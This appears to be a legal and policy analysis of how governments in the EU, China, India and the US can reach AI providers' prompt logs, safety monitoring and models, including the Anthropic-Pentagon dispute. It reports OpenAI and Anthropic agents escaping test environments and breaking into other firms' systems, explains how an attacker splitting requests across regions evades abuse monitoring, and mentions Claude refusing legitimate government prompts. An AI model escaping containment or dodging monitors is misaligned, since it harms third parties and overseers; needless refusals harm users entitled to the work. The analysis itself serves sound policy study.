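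Article 48 is not an absolute bar, because it preserves other grounds for transfer. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, says that for any disclosure a company needs both a legal basis for handing over the data and a valid ground for transferring it out of the EU. Without a treaty, the company may still be able to rely on exceptions for emergencies, legal claims and important public interests recognised in EU law. If armed attackers had used a chatbot to plan an assault on an American hospital, an emergency disclosure could be lawful. Handing over a month of an insurer's prompts for a tax investigation would be much harder to defend.

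The rule's protection also depends on where the data is held. If a European subsidiary holds the only copy and its American parent cannot obtain it, the subsidiary can refuse and direct the investigators to the treaty. If the safety log is already in Virginia, Article 48 only gives the provider an argument in an American court. The GDPR's fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover may carry more weight with that court than France's blocking law does, if the provider can show that a regulator is likely to fine it.

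The Data Act has applied a similar rule to non-personal data since September 2025. Article 32 requires cloud companies to take adequate technical, legal and organisational measures to prevent foreign government access that would conflict with EU or national law. This protects material such as source code and chemical formulas, which often appear in prompts but may not identify anyone. It could arguably also protect a model's weights stored on a European server.

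If there is no treaty and obeying the foreign order would risk breaking EU law, the cloud company may comply only if the foreign legal system requires the order to be specific and proportionate and lets a court review the company's objection and consider the interests that EU law protects. The company must then disclose only the minimum permissible amount of data. It must inform the customer first, although it can delay notice while a criminal investigation requires secrecy. A foreign gag order can therefore be compatible with the Data Act, at least temporarily.

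### The e-Evidence Regulation

Since 18 August 2026, the e-Evidence Regulation has let authorities in one EU member state send orders for data directly to a service provider's representative in another. The provider has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency. A prosecutor can order disclosure of basic subscriber details. Orders for content require a judge or court and generally concern crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, though certain offences, including some cybercrimes, qualify whatever the maximum sentence. Authorities can separately order the provider to preserve data for 60 days, and this period can be extended.

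Suppose a German judge wants prompts from OpenAI's Irish company. If the regulation covers ChatGPT, the judge can send the order directly to OpenAI's designated representative. If the order seeks content, the judge must normally also notify an Irish authority, which can refuse the order on limited grounds, such as a manifest breach of fundamental rights. The judge does not have to notify the Irish authority if the crime took place in Germany and the suspect lives there.

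Whether the regulation applies to an AI provider depends on how its product works. It covers communications services, other services that let users communicate with each other, and services that store or process data for users if storage is "a defining component". A cloud company that hosts models is clearly covered. A chatbot that saves years of conversations for its users probably is too, because the history is part of what they use. There is a good argument that an API that returns an answer and keeps no history for the customer is not covered. Keeping a safety log should not change that, since the provider stores the log for its own purposes.

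The safety log may also affect which company an authority can approach. Under the regulation, an authority must address its order to the controller first, and can go to a processor only if it cannot identify the controller or if contacting the controller might harm the investigation. In the Madrid case, the authority would ordinarily have to go to the insurer. But if the AI provider is a controller for its safety log, and if the regulation covers its service, the authority has a stronger argument for going to the provider directly. If the customer held the records, the provider would have less to hand over, especially since the regulation does not oblige companies to decrypt data.

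American law can conflict with such an order. If the Stored Communications Act covers a chatbot, it generally bars the provider from giving content to a foreign government unless that government has a CLOUD Act agreement. The e-Evidence Regulation lets the provider object within ten days. If the authority maintains its order, a court in the authority's country weighs the interests behind the foreign law, the case's links to each country and the possible penalties for the provider. American judges do similar balancing, with the same drawback that each country's judges decide how much another country's law should count.

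### The AI Act's duty to track incidents

The AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that presumptively includes any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. They must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft, and track, document and report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

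A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, but Meta refused. A signatory must send a first report within two days if its model is involved in serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days if the model's own security is seriously breached, and within ten days if the model is involved in a death. It must keep incident documentation for at least five years.

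Neither the Act nor the code requires a provider to store every prompt. The code suggests several ways to monitor a model after release, including privacy-preserving logging, user feedback and incident forms. A provider with zero data retention can therefore comply by collecting reports from its customers. But it may have trouble reconstructing what happened, particularly if the customer caused the harm and doesn't want to report it.

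The Act leaves the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive in force, so a provider's incident duties do not exempt it from the limits on sensitive data. In most cases it can satisfy both sets of rules by keeping detailed evidence of actual incidents and much less data about other users. The rules are hardest to reconcile for cross-session detection, which also depends on ordinary users' records.

The Digital Services Act comes closer to a duty to warn the police. A hosting service, which stores information that its users supply, must promptly report any information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. Suspicion is a lower threshold than the "credible and imminent" planning that OpenAI looked for in the Tumbler Ridge case. It is unclear whether the duty applies to saved ChatGPT conversations, because ChatGPT is designated as a search engine. The Act also forbids governments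 to impose a general duty to monitor on the services it covers, so a hosting service need not search for evidence of such crimes.

### The Commission's access to models

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and any further information it needs to assess compliance, which could include incident records containing users' prompts. If those documents are insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. A provider that refuses access faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

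Article 92 lets the Commission request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but it does not mention weights. A provider can argue that the omission was deliberate, because the Act mentions weights in its rules on open-source models. The Commission can reply that "technical means" is broad and that some tests require more than an API. For instance, an evaluator has to be able to change a model's weights to learn whether someone could remove its safeguards by further training.

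The Commission's experts would not need a copy of the model to run such a test. They could work on the provider's own servers, under its security controls, and leave with only the results. Article 92 probably supports such access. Demanding a copy to keep would be much harder to justify as proportionate, since a leak could let others run the model without any monitoring. The Act does not give the Commission the power to operate a provider's model for its own use.

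The first major test of these powers may concern the companies' own AI agents. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December the Commission had opened no formal proceedings, and a spokesperson said it was still assessing the companies' replies.

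*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could nevertheless amount to a failure of risk assessment. The Commission could also argue that the exemption does not apply, because it excludes testing "in real world conditions". The companies can answer that this phrase refers to planned trials outside the laboratory, and that neither company meant its agents to reach real systems.

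## Data that must stay in the country: China, India and regional processing

Chinese law restricts sending data abroad, bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without approval, and requires them to help Chinese security agencies. India mostly lets companies export data but requires them to keep logs and hand them over on demand. Providers respond by letting customers choose the region where their data is processed, and with some providers that choice reduces misuse monitoring.

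### Storage and export under Chinese law

Article 39 of China's Cybersecurity Law sets the strictest storage duty, requiring operators of critical information infrastructure to store personal information and "important data" from their Chinese operations inside the country. These operators run networks in fields such as finance, energy, transport and public services, where a failure or leak could seriously endanger national security or the public interest. They may send the data abroad only if they truly need to and pass a security assessment. According to a translator's note in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), Hong Kong counts as abroad.

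The *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) extends the storage duty to other companies that handle large amounts of personal information. Smaller companies can export it after a government assessment, with a certificate, or under a standard contract with the recipient. Regulators relaxed these rules in March 2024. A company outside critical infrastructure can now export non-sensitive information about fewer than 100,000 people a year without an assessment, certificate or standard contract. It needs an assessment if it exports information about more than one million people in a year, or sensitive information about 10,000 or more. Exporting important data requires an assessment at any volume.

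Chinese regulators also treat remote access as an export. If a foreign AI provider kept its logs in Shanghai and an analyst in San Francisco opened one, the provider would have exported it, even if the file never left the server. A few flagged conversations might fall below the export thresholds, unless they contained health or bank details. Cross-session detection from abroad would be much harder to arrange, because it needs the records of ordinary users as well as suspects. The provider could instead run the analysis in China and employ reviewers there.

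China allows monitoring, and its Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. If they discover prohibited content, they must stop its transmission, preserve the records and report it to the authorities. Prohibited content includes malicious software, which an American provider would also want to stop, and incitement to subvert state power. A provider that built a system in China to catch hackers would probably have to use it against political speech too.

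### Foreign police and Chinese intelligence agencies

Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored in the mainland to foreign courts or police without official approval. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law repeats the ban for personal information. According to the law firm Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021), Article 36 applies to multinational companies with operations in China. For serious violations of Article 36, the authorities can fine a company up to five million yuan and revoke its business licence (DigiChina, *Data Security Law of the People’s Republic of China*, 2021). Under the same law, the maximum fine for refusing to give data to Chinese police or security agencies is 500,000 yuan.

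An American provider with logs in Shanghai could face a true conflict of laws if the FBI served a warrant under the CLOUD Act. China has no CLOUD Act agreement with the United States, so the provider could only ask an American judge to give weight to Chinese law.

The ban also affects voluntary warnings. If reviewers in Shanghai found a plan to attack a hospital in Ohio, they could not send the conversation to the FBI without approval. Sending it to the provider's headquarters would not breach Article 36, because a safety team is not a police force, but the export rules would still apply. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, notes that those rules cover internal investigations. Article 36 would no longer cover a copy that was lawfully in Virginia, because the ban applies to data stored in mainland China.

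Chinese agencies could demand the same records. The *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work and keep what they learn about it secret. Authorised officers can question people and inspect or take files. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction is a crime. The *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), as published by China Daily, also requires internet companies to assist espionage investigations.

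China's intelligence law requires assistance only "in accordance with the law", so a company could argue that it may refuse an unlawful demand. This protection is weak because the law lets people report abuses to the authorities but does not provide for a court hearing before a company has to comply. American intelligence demands can be just as secret, but a company can challenge a Section 702 directive before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court.

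### Apple's iCloud transfer

Apple's experience suggests that a foreign provider would have to give up sole control of its logs to keep them in China. On 28 February 2018, after the Cybersecurity Law took effect, Apple handed operation of iCloud for mainland Chinese accounts to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data (GCBD), a company owned by the provincial government of Guizhou. The new terms of service gave both companies access to users' data.

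Apple also moved the encryption keys for these accounts from the United States to China. While the keys were in the United States, Chinese police who wanted readable content had to go through the American legal system. Apple said it would control the keys and had created no backdoor. But that control gives little protection if local authorities can order the people who manage the keys to use them.

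The New York Times reported in May 2021 that GCBD had become the legal owner of the data and that the Chinese authorities sent their demands to GCBD. This helped Apple because American law generally forbids American companies to give the content of communications to the Chinese police. According to company figures cited by the newspaper, Apple gave the Chinese authorities no iCloud content in the three years before the Cybersecurity Law took effect and contested 42 requests for it. In the next three years it provided content in nine cases and contested three requests. These figures cover only formal requests and do not show whether officials obtained data in other ways.

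If an AI provider adopted Apple's arrangement in China, a local operator would hold the prompts and safety scores, and the provider's own investigators would need a lawful export route to see them. Chinese agencies could get the records without telling the provider. Local processing would also require a copy of the model's weights in China, an issue Apple did not face when it moved stored backups.

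### Anthropic's refusal to serve Chinese-controlled companies

Anthropic has chosen not to serve China. Its terms excluded customers there, but Chinese companies kept using Claude through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic barred organisations controlled from unsupported regions, including any more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based there. The rule applies wherever the customer operates, so it covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

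Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives compelled data sharing as a central reason for the restrictions. Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and Anthropic argues that these companies find the pressure hard to resist wherever they operate and whatever their employees want. Anthropic also feared that the companies would use Claude's answers to train competing models, a technique called distillation.

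OpenAI had already blocked Chinese access to its API in 2024, although Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described Anthropic's decision as the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reported that the ownership test was new and that the decision could cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. The Decoder named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies the rule could affect.

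Soon after the decision, the researcher Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind, citing disagreement with the company's statements about China as one reason.

Ownership is an imperfect test of whom a government can compel. An American manufacturer with a thousand employees in Shanghai passes the test, although Chinese agencies can make demands of those employees. A Chinese-owned design studio in Paris fails it even if it keeps no data in China. Other governments could also apply Anthropic's reasoning to American providers, which must obey secret demands from US intelligence agencies. American companies can resist those demands in court, which limits the comparison, but a European ministry may still see the demands as a reason to avoid Claude.

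Refusing these customers means Anthropic doesn't have to keep logs in China, but it doesn't stop people from lying about who they are. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Enforcing an ownership rule therefore requires monitoring. Customers who obey the rule can switch to Chinese models with published weights, which no American provider monitors.

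### India's duty to keep logs

India's cyber-incident agency, CERT-In, issued a direction in April 2022 that requires service providers, data centres and other companies to keep logs of their computer systems for a rolling 180 days. They must report serious incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours, and provide logs with the report or when CERT-In orders them to. The direction requires storage within Indian jurisdiction. But CERT-In's later guidance accepts storage abroad if the company can produce the logs within a reasonable time, so the agency is evidently more concerned with access to the logs than with their location.

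CERT-In's direction does not clearly require anyone to keep prompts. The guidance gives examples of logs to keep, such as firewall, web-server and application logs. A provider with zero data retention could record the account, time and IP address of each request without keeping its text. But if the provider's application logs include prompts, CERT-In might be able to obtain them.

A stricter part of the direction required VPN companies, which hide their users' internet addresses, to record customers' names and contact details and keep them for five years. Rather than comply, ExpressVPN, Surfshark and NordVPN removed their physical servers from India in 2022. An AI provider could also remove its servers, but CERT-In considers foreign companies that serve Indian users to be subject to the direction.

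India's Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, published in November 2025, require a company that decides how to use personal data to keep that data, traffic data and processing logs for at least a year, for purposes that include government access on security grounds. The government can forbid the company to reveal that it has demanded access. The rules generally allow companies to send personal data abroad, but the government can restrict foreign states' access to it and require designated large companies to keep certain data in India. The rules gave companies 18 months to comply with most of these duties.

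If the one-year duty covers prompts that contain personal data, an Indian bank could not rely on zero data retention alone. The bank decides how to use its customers' data, so it would have to ensure that someone kept a record. Holding the records itself would suit the bank better, because it could answer government requests while the AI provider held no copy. But records under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing expire after 30 days, so the bank would need a separate archive.

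Longer retention would help a provider catch slow attacks, but it would also give the state up to a year of records about people whom nobody suspects of anything.

### What choosing a region changes

A customer that chooses a region for OpenAI's API usually gets different monitoring as well as a different location. Outside the United States, OpenAI requires approval for zero data retention or for Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps customer content out of the abuse logs but leaves other API features available. European customers can instead accept Private Retention or Safety Retention, under which OpenAI keeps some content. The customer becomes responsible for ensuring that its users follow OpenAI's policies.

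OpenAI does not explain the condition, but it may find keeping no content easier than building a separate review system in every region. General localization rules do not require a provider to discard content, since it could store the logs locally and employ local reviewers.

OpenAI's *Expanding data residency access to business customers worldwide* (2025) lists India among the available regions, but according to the current API documentation, OpenAI offers only storage there. It offers regional processing only in the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates, and may temporarily store an Indian customer's prompts abroad while processing them.

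Microsoft treats region and monitoring as separate choices, so a customer that wants no human review has to apply for that. Microsoft warns that abuse detection may be less accurate without human reviewers. If automated checks then find severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access or ask the customer to turn human review back on.

Anthropic's own API offers much less choice of location. A customer can require processing in the United States or allow it anywhere, but Anthropic's *Data residency* lists the United States as the only storage location. According to Anthropic's *Where are your servers located?*, safety review can take place in any country where Anthropic or its affiliates operate. Customers who need storage and processing in India, Japan or another region can use Claude through a cloud company, as Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are*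 explains.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has changed how it applies Anthropic's 30-day rule. The setting that shared customers' prompts with Anthropic is now labelled "legacy". AWS also offers a setting under which its own staff review content and Anthropic does not receive it. Customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards have zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until 31 December 2026, after which AWS will keep their traffic for up to 30 days.

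| Service | Effect of choosing a region on monitoring | Where flagged content is stored | Where human reviewers work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Outside the US, requires reduced monitoring or ZDR, with two more options in Europe | Usually not stored under reduced monitoring or ZDR, except suspected child abuse images | Not specified |
| Microsoft-hosted OpenAI models | None | The customer's geography | In the European Economic Area for deployments there; elsewhere not specified |
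| Anthropic API | None, and storage is only in the US | United States | Any country where Anthropic or its affiliates operate |
| Fable 5 and 5.1 on Amazon Bedrock | None | Within AWS, in the region that processed the request | AWS staff, country not specified |

Microsoft's European arrangement comes closest to full monitoring within one region. Microsoft's reviewers can still read flagged prompts, and both the reviewers and the data are in Europe. For Indian customers, Microsoft promises local storage but not local reviewers, so an employee abroad may open the records.

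### An attacker in three regions

Suppose an extortionist opens accounts in Frankfurt, Mumbai and Tokyo. He uses the Frankfurt account to ask about weaknesses in a hospital's remote-access software and how to test a password list. He uses the Mumbai account to ask for scripts that copy and compress large numbers of files, and the Tokyo account to ask for a payment demand and advice on moving cryptocurrency. Each pair of requests could come from an honest user.

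Separating data by region makes attackers harder to detect, as the invented numbers used earlier for Anthropic's retention rule illustrate. The odds that an account belonged to an attacker started at one in a million, and each suspicious request multiplied them by 15. In addition, 2% of ordinary accounts made each request. If an attacker makes two such requests in each of three regions, each local system calculates only a 0.02% probability that the account belongs to an attacker. In a region with ten million accounts, about 4,000 ordinary users will have made the same two requests. If the provider could combine all six requests and knew that they came from one person, the probability would be 92%.

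The provider could make that calculation without exporting the prompts. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so it would need only a single score from each region. Two requests multiply the odds by 225, which gives a score of about 5.4 in natural logarithms, and the three regions together give 16.2. The starting odds of one in a million correspond to −13.8. The sum is 2.4, which converts to odds of about 11 to 1, or 92% as before. Sharing scores gives the same result as sharing prompts in this example, but only because the requests are assumed to be independent and the provider knows which accounts to combine.

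Hashes can help link the accounts. A hash is a fixed-length code that a program calculates from a piece of data, and the same input always produces the same code. If the attacker paid for all three accounts with one card, each region could send a hash of the card number, and the matching codes would link the accounts. An attacker who used a different stolen card for each account would escape this check, so the provider would also need to compare internet addresses, devices or files.

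Exact hashes work poorly for recognising reworded prompts, because changing one letter produces a completely different hash. A provider could instead export an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so that similar prompts have similar numbers. But an embedding reveals more about the text than a hash does, and researchers have reconstructed passages from embeddings.

Ordinary hashes can also expose their inputs. There are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, so a computer can hash them all and look for a match. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents outsiders from doing this, but not anyone who has the key. European law will usually still treat a hashed identifier as personal data if the provider holding it can match it to an account. Chinese export rules may cover it too, although a short list of suspects could fall below the volume thresholds if it contained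 nothing sensitive.

A combined score can justify suspending three accounts, but an investigator can't tell from it whether the user was an extortionist or a security firm testing a hospital's defences. Reviewers in each region would have to read the local records and report their conclusions. When the provider discovered a new method of attack, headquarters could send the same teams a detection rule to search their logs with, instead of collecting their data. Neither the review nor the search is possible in a region where the provider kept no content, unless the customer has a copy and agrees to search it.

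## AI models on classified United States military networks

Anthropic supplied the American military with models whose use it could not observe or stop. The details became public through a 2026 lawsuit, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose and the government tried to ban it from federal business. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the day the government announced the ban, and says it kept far more control.

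### What Anthropic could see and stop

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* of 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California compared Claude Gov's safeguards with those on the commercial model.

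| Layer of protection | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions | Anthropic trains the model but cannot alter it after delivery |
| Monitoring | Detects harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | Anthropic can enforce it by blocking requests and closing accounts | A purely contractual limit that Anthropic cannot enforce technically |

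The usage policy for military work was also looser, allowing offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision.

Most of what the court knew about Claude Gov came from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. He said that once Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. To replace a model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud companies test before approving. Anthropic had a motive to play down its control, because the government was accusing it of being able to sabotage military systems. However, the Pentagon offered no evidence against Ramasamy's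 account and largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic had a backdoor.

If an analyst had used Claude Gov to search the messages of thousands of Americans, the software might have recorded high risk scores, but Anthropic would not have known. Anthropic had less control over Claude Gov than it has under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, where the customer holds the records but real-time classifiers can still block a request.

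### Why classified networks shut the provider out

American secrecy rules let people see classified information only if they have a security clearance and need the information for their work. Disclosing it to anyone else can be a crime. A prompt that quotes a classified report is classified, and so is an answer that summarises it. Even a risk label may be classified if it reveals what an intelligence agency is working on. Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance, obtained after 18 months of vetting. A facility clearance makes a company eligible for classified work but does not entitle its safety team to read what users type.

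Classified networks are also separate from the public internet, and someone has to review material before it leaves them. A provider therefore can't easily check whether a suspicious pattern inside the network matches one outside it. The regional scores described earlier let a provider combine evidence without exporting prompts, but on a classified network they would need the government's approval.

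Claude Gov's safeguard could not intervene because it was designed without that ability, not because the network was secret or isolated. A classifier can run beside the model inside a closed network and block an answer without sending anything out. There are good reasons for leaving that ability out. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A mistaken refusal of that kind during a military operation could lead to deaths.

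### The dispute over "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told the company to remove all its usage restrictions and permit all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

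Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two bans. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where mistakes could kill people. On surveillance, he objected that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, agencies can buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers. Human analysts could never read all of it, but a model might turn it into profiles of millions of people. A contract that permits every lawful use offers little protection against uses the law does not yet address.

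Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic representatives on 24 February. According to an account that the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

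The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept and give priority to orders needed for national defence. Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Act against Anthropic, so no court decided whether it permits such an order. Anthropic could have pointed to regulations under the Act that let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale. The government could have replied that terms negotiated for one department were not regular terms. An order to drop the two bans would have changed little technically, since Anthropic had no means of enforcing them. An order to retrain the model never to refuse a military request would have gone much further.

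Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On 3 March, he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes.

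The Pentagon's reasons came mainly from a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a military operation, that it wanted a role in approving operations, and that it had become hostile in the press. The claim about approval referred to a meeting where, by Michael's account, Anthropic said the Pentagon would have to call it for permission to make an exception to one of the bans. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any other control over operations.

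Michael also relied on an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article on the AI disputes site Bot Mutiny, says that press reports Anthropic submitted to the court linked the incident to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and to the contractor Palantir. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Since Anthropic could not read the prompts, it must have learned of the operation another way, much as Microsoft acted against an Israeli military unit after newspaper reports. The incident shows why a military customer might want its supplier to know as little as possible.

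### Two rulings under two statutes

Judge Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. The statute before her, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She concluded that it targets covert acts and hacks, not a company that openly refuses a contract term. Hegseth also had to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but he discussed none in his letters to the committees.

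Lin also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. Officials had not acted as though they feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national defence, and on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, then the company's newest model. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose a supplier other than Anthropic.

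Hegseth's other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review a designation under that Act. In April it refused to suspend this one while it considered the case, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The Act covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority gave both verbs neutral meanings, so the company's good intentions made no difference. The majority took "manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control something skilfully, and "deny" to mean decline to allow something.

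Anthropic argued that it could not switch off a deployed model. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the military cannot keep using old versions forever. The judges also noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes their concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

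That concern is reasonable, because testing may miss a refusal that occurs only in rare circumstances. But it applies to every supplier. The government conceded before Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon also decides when to deploy a new version.

| | Judge Lin's ruling, 27 August | D.C. Circuit's ruling, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
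| Who can pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Hostile purpose | Required | Not required |
| Why the government acted | Mainly to punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

Both rulings can stand because they concern separate designations under different legal definitions. Bot Mutiny reported that the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. Her judgment also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The D.C. Circuit's ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's own information systems, including those that contractors build. A company that makes military radios can apparently still use Claude for its payroll, but it cannot build Claude into a system for the Pentagon.

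The two courts' findings on motive are much harder to reconcile. Lin relied on the announcements in which Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic's rhetoric and ideology, and on Michael's complaints about the press. The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the contract negotiations and to the government's judgement on national security. Its finding explains why the government stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to stop every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic. The government conceded before Lin that no statute authorised that order.

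Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who supported the request. On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* in Clearinghouse's database of civil rights litigation.

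The government was expected to appeal Lin's August judgment, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). It had already appealed her March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

If the September ruling survives, it will affect other providers' safeguards. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Under the majority's definition, a classifier that blocks a military user's request also "denies" the product's function. A provider that can enforce its restrictions technically may therefore be easier to designate than one that, like Anthropic, can rely only on a contract. The secretary would still have to find a risk to national security, and he is unlikely to do so while the provider accepts his terms.

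### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February. It published parts of the wording the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), and added two provisions on 2 March. It argued that other AI companies relied mainly on usage policies in national security work, while its own agreement combined a contract with technical controls and staff. Lin's later findings about Claude Gov fit this description of other companies.

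Under the agreement, OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, not on edge devices such as drones or field computers. OpenAI keeps full control over its safety system, including classifiers that it runs and updates, and will not supply models without safeguards. Engineers with security clearances work with the government, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI says this arrangement lets it independently verify that the Pentagon respects three limits, which cover mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

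The published contract wording is narrower. It begins by allowing the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes", subject to operational requirements and established safety procedures.

| Subject | Published contract wording | OpenAI's description |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No independent direction of them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | No use to direct autonomous weapons |
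| Domestic surveillance | No intentional surveillance or deliberate tracking of Americans, including with purchased data | No mass domestic surveillance |
| High-stakes decisions | No taking over decisions for which the same rules require human approval | No high-stakes automated decisions |
| Intelligence agencies | None published | Agencies such as the NSA need a new agreement |
| Later changes in law | One weapons directive cited by date | Today's standards continue to apply |
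| Classifiers and cleared staff | None published | OpenAI runs the classifiers and keeps cleared staff involved |

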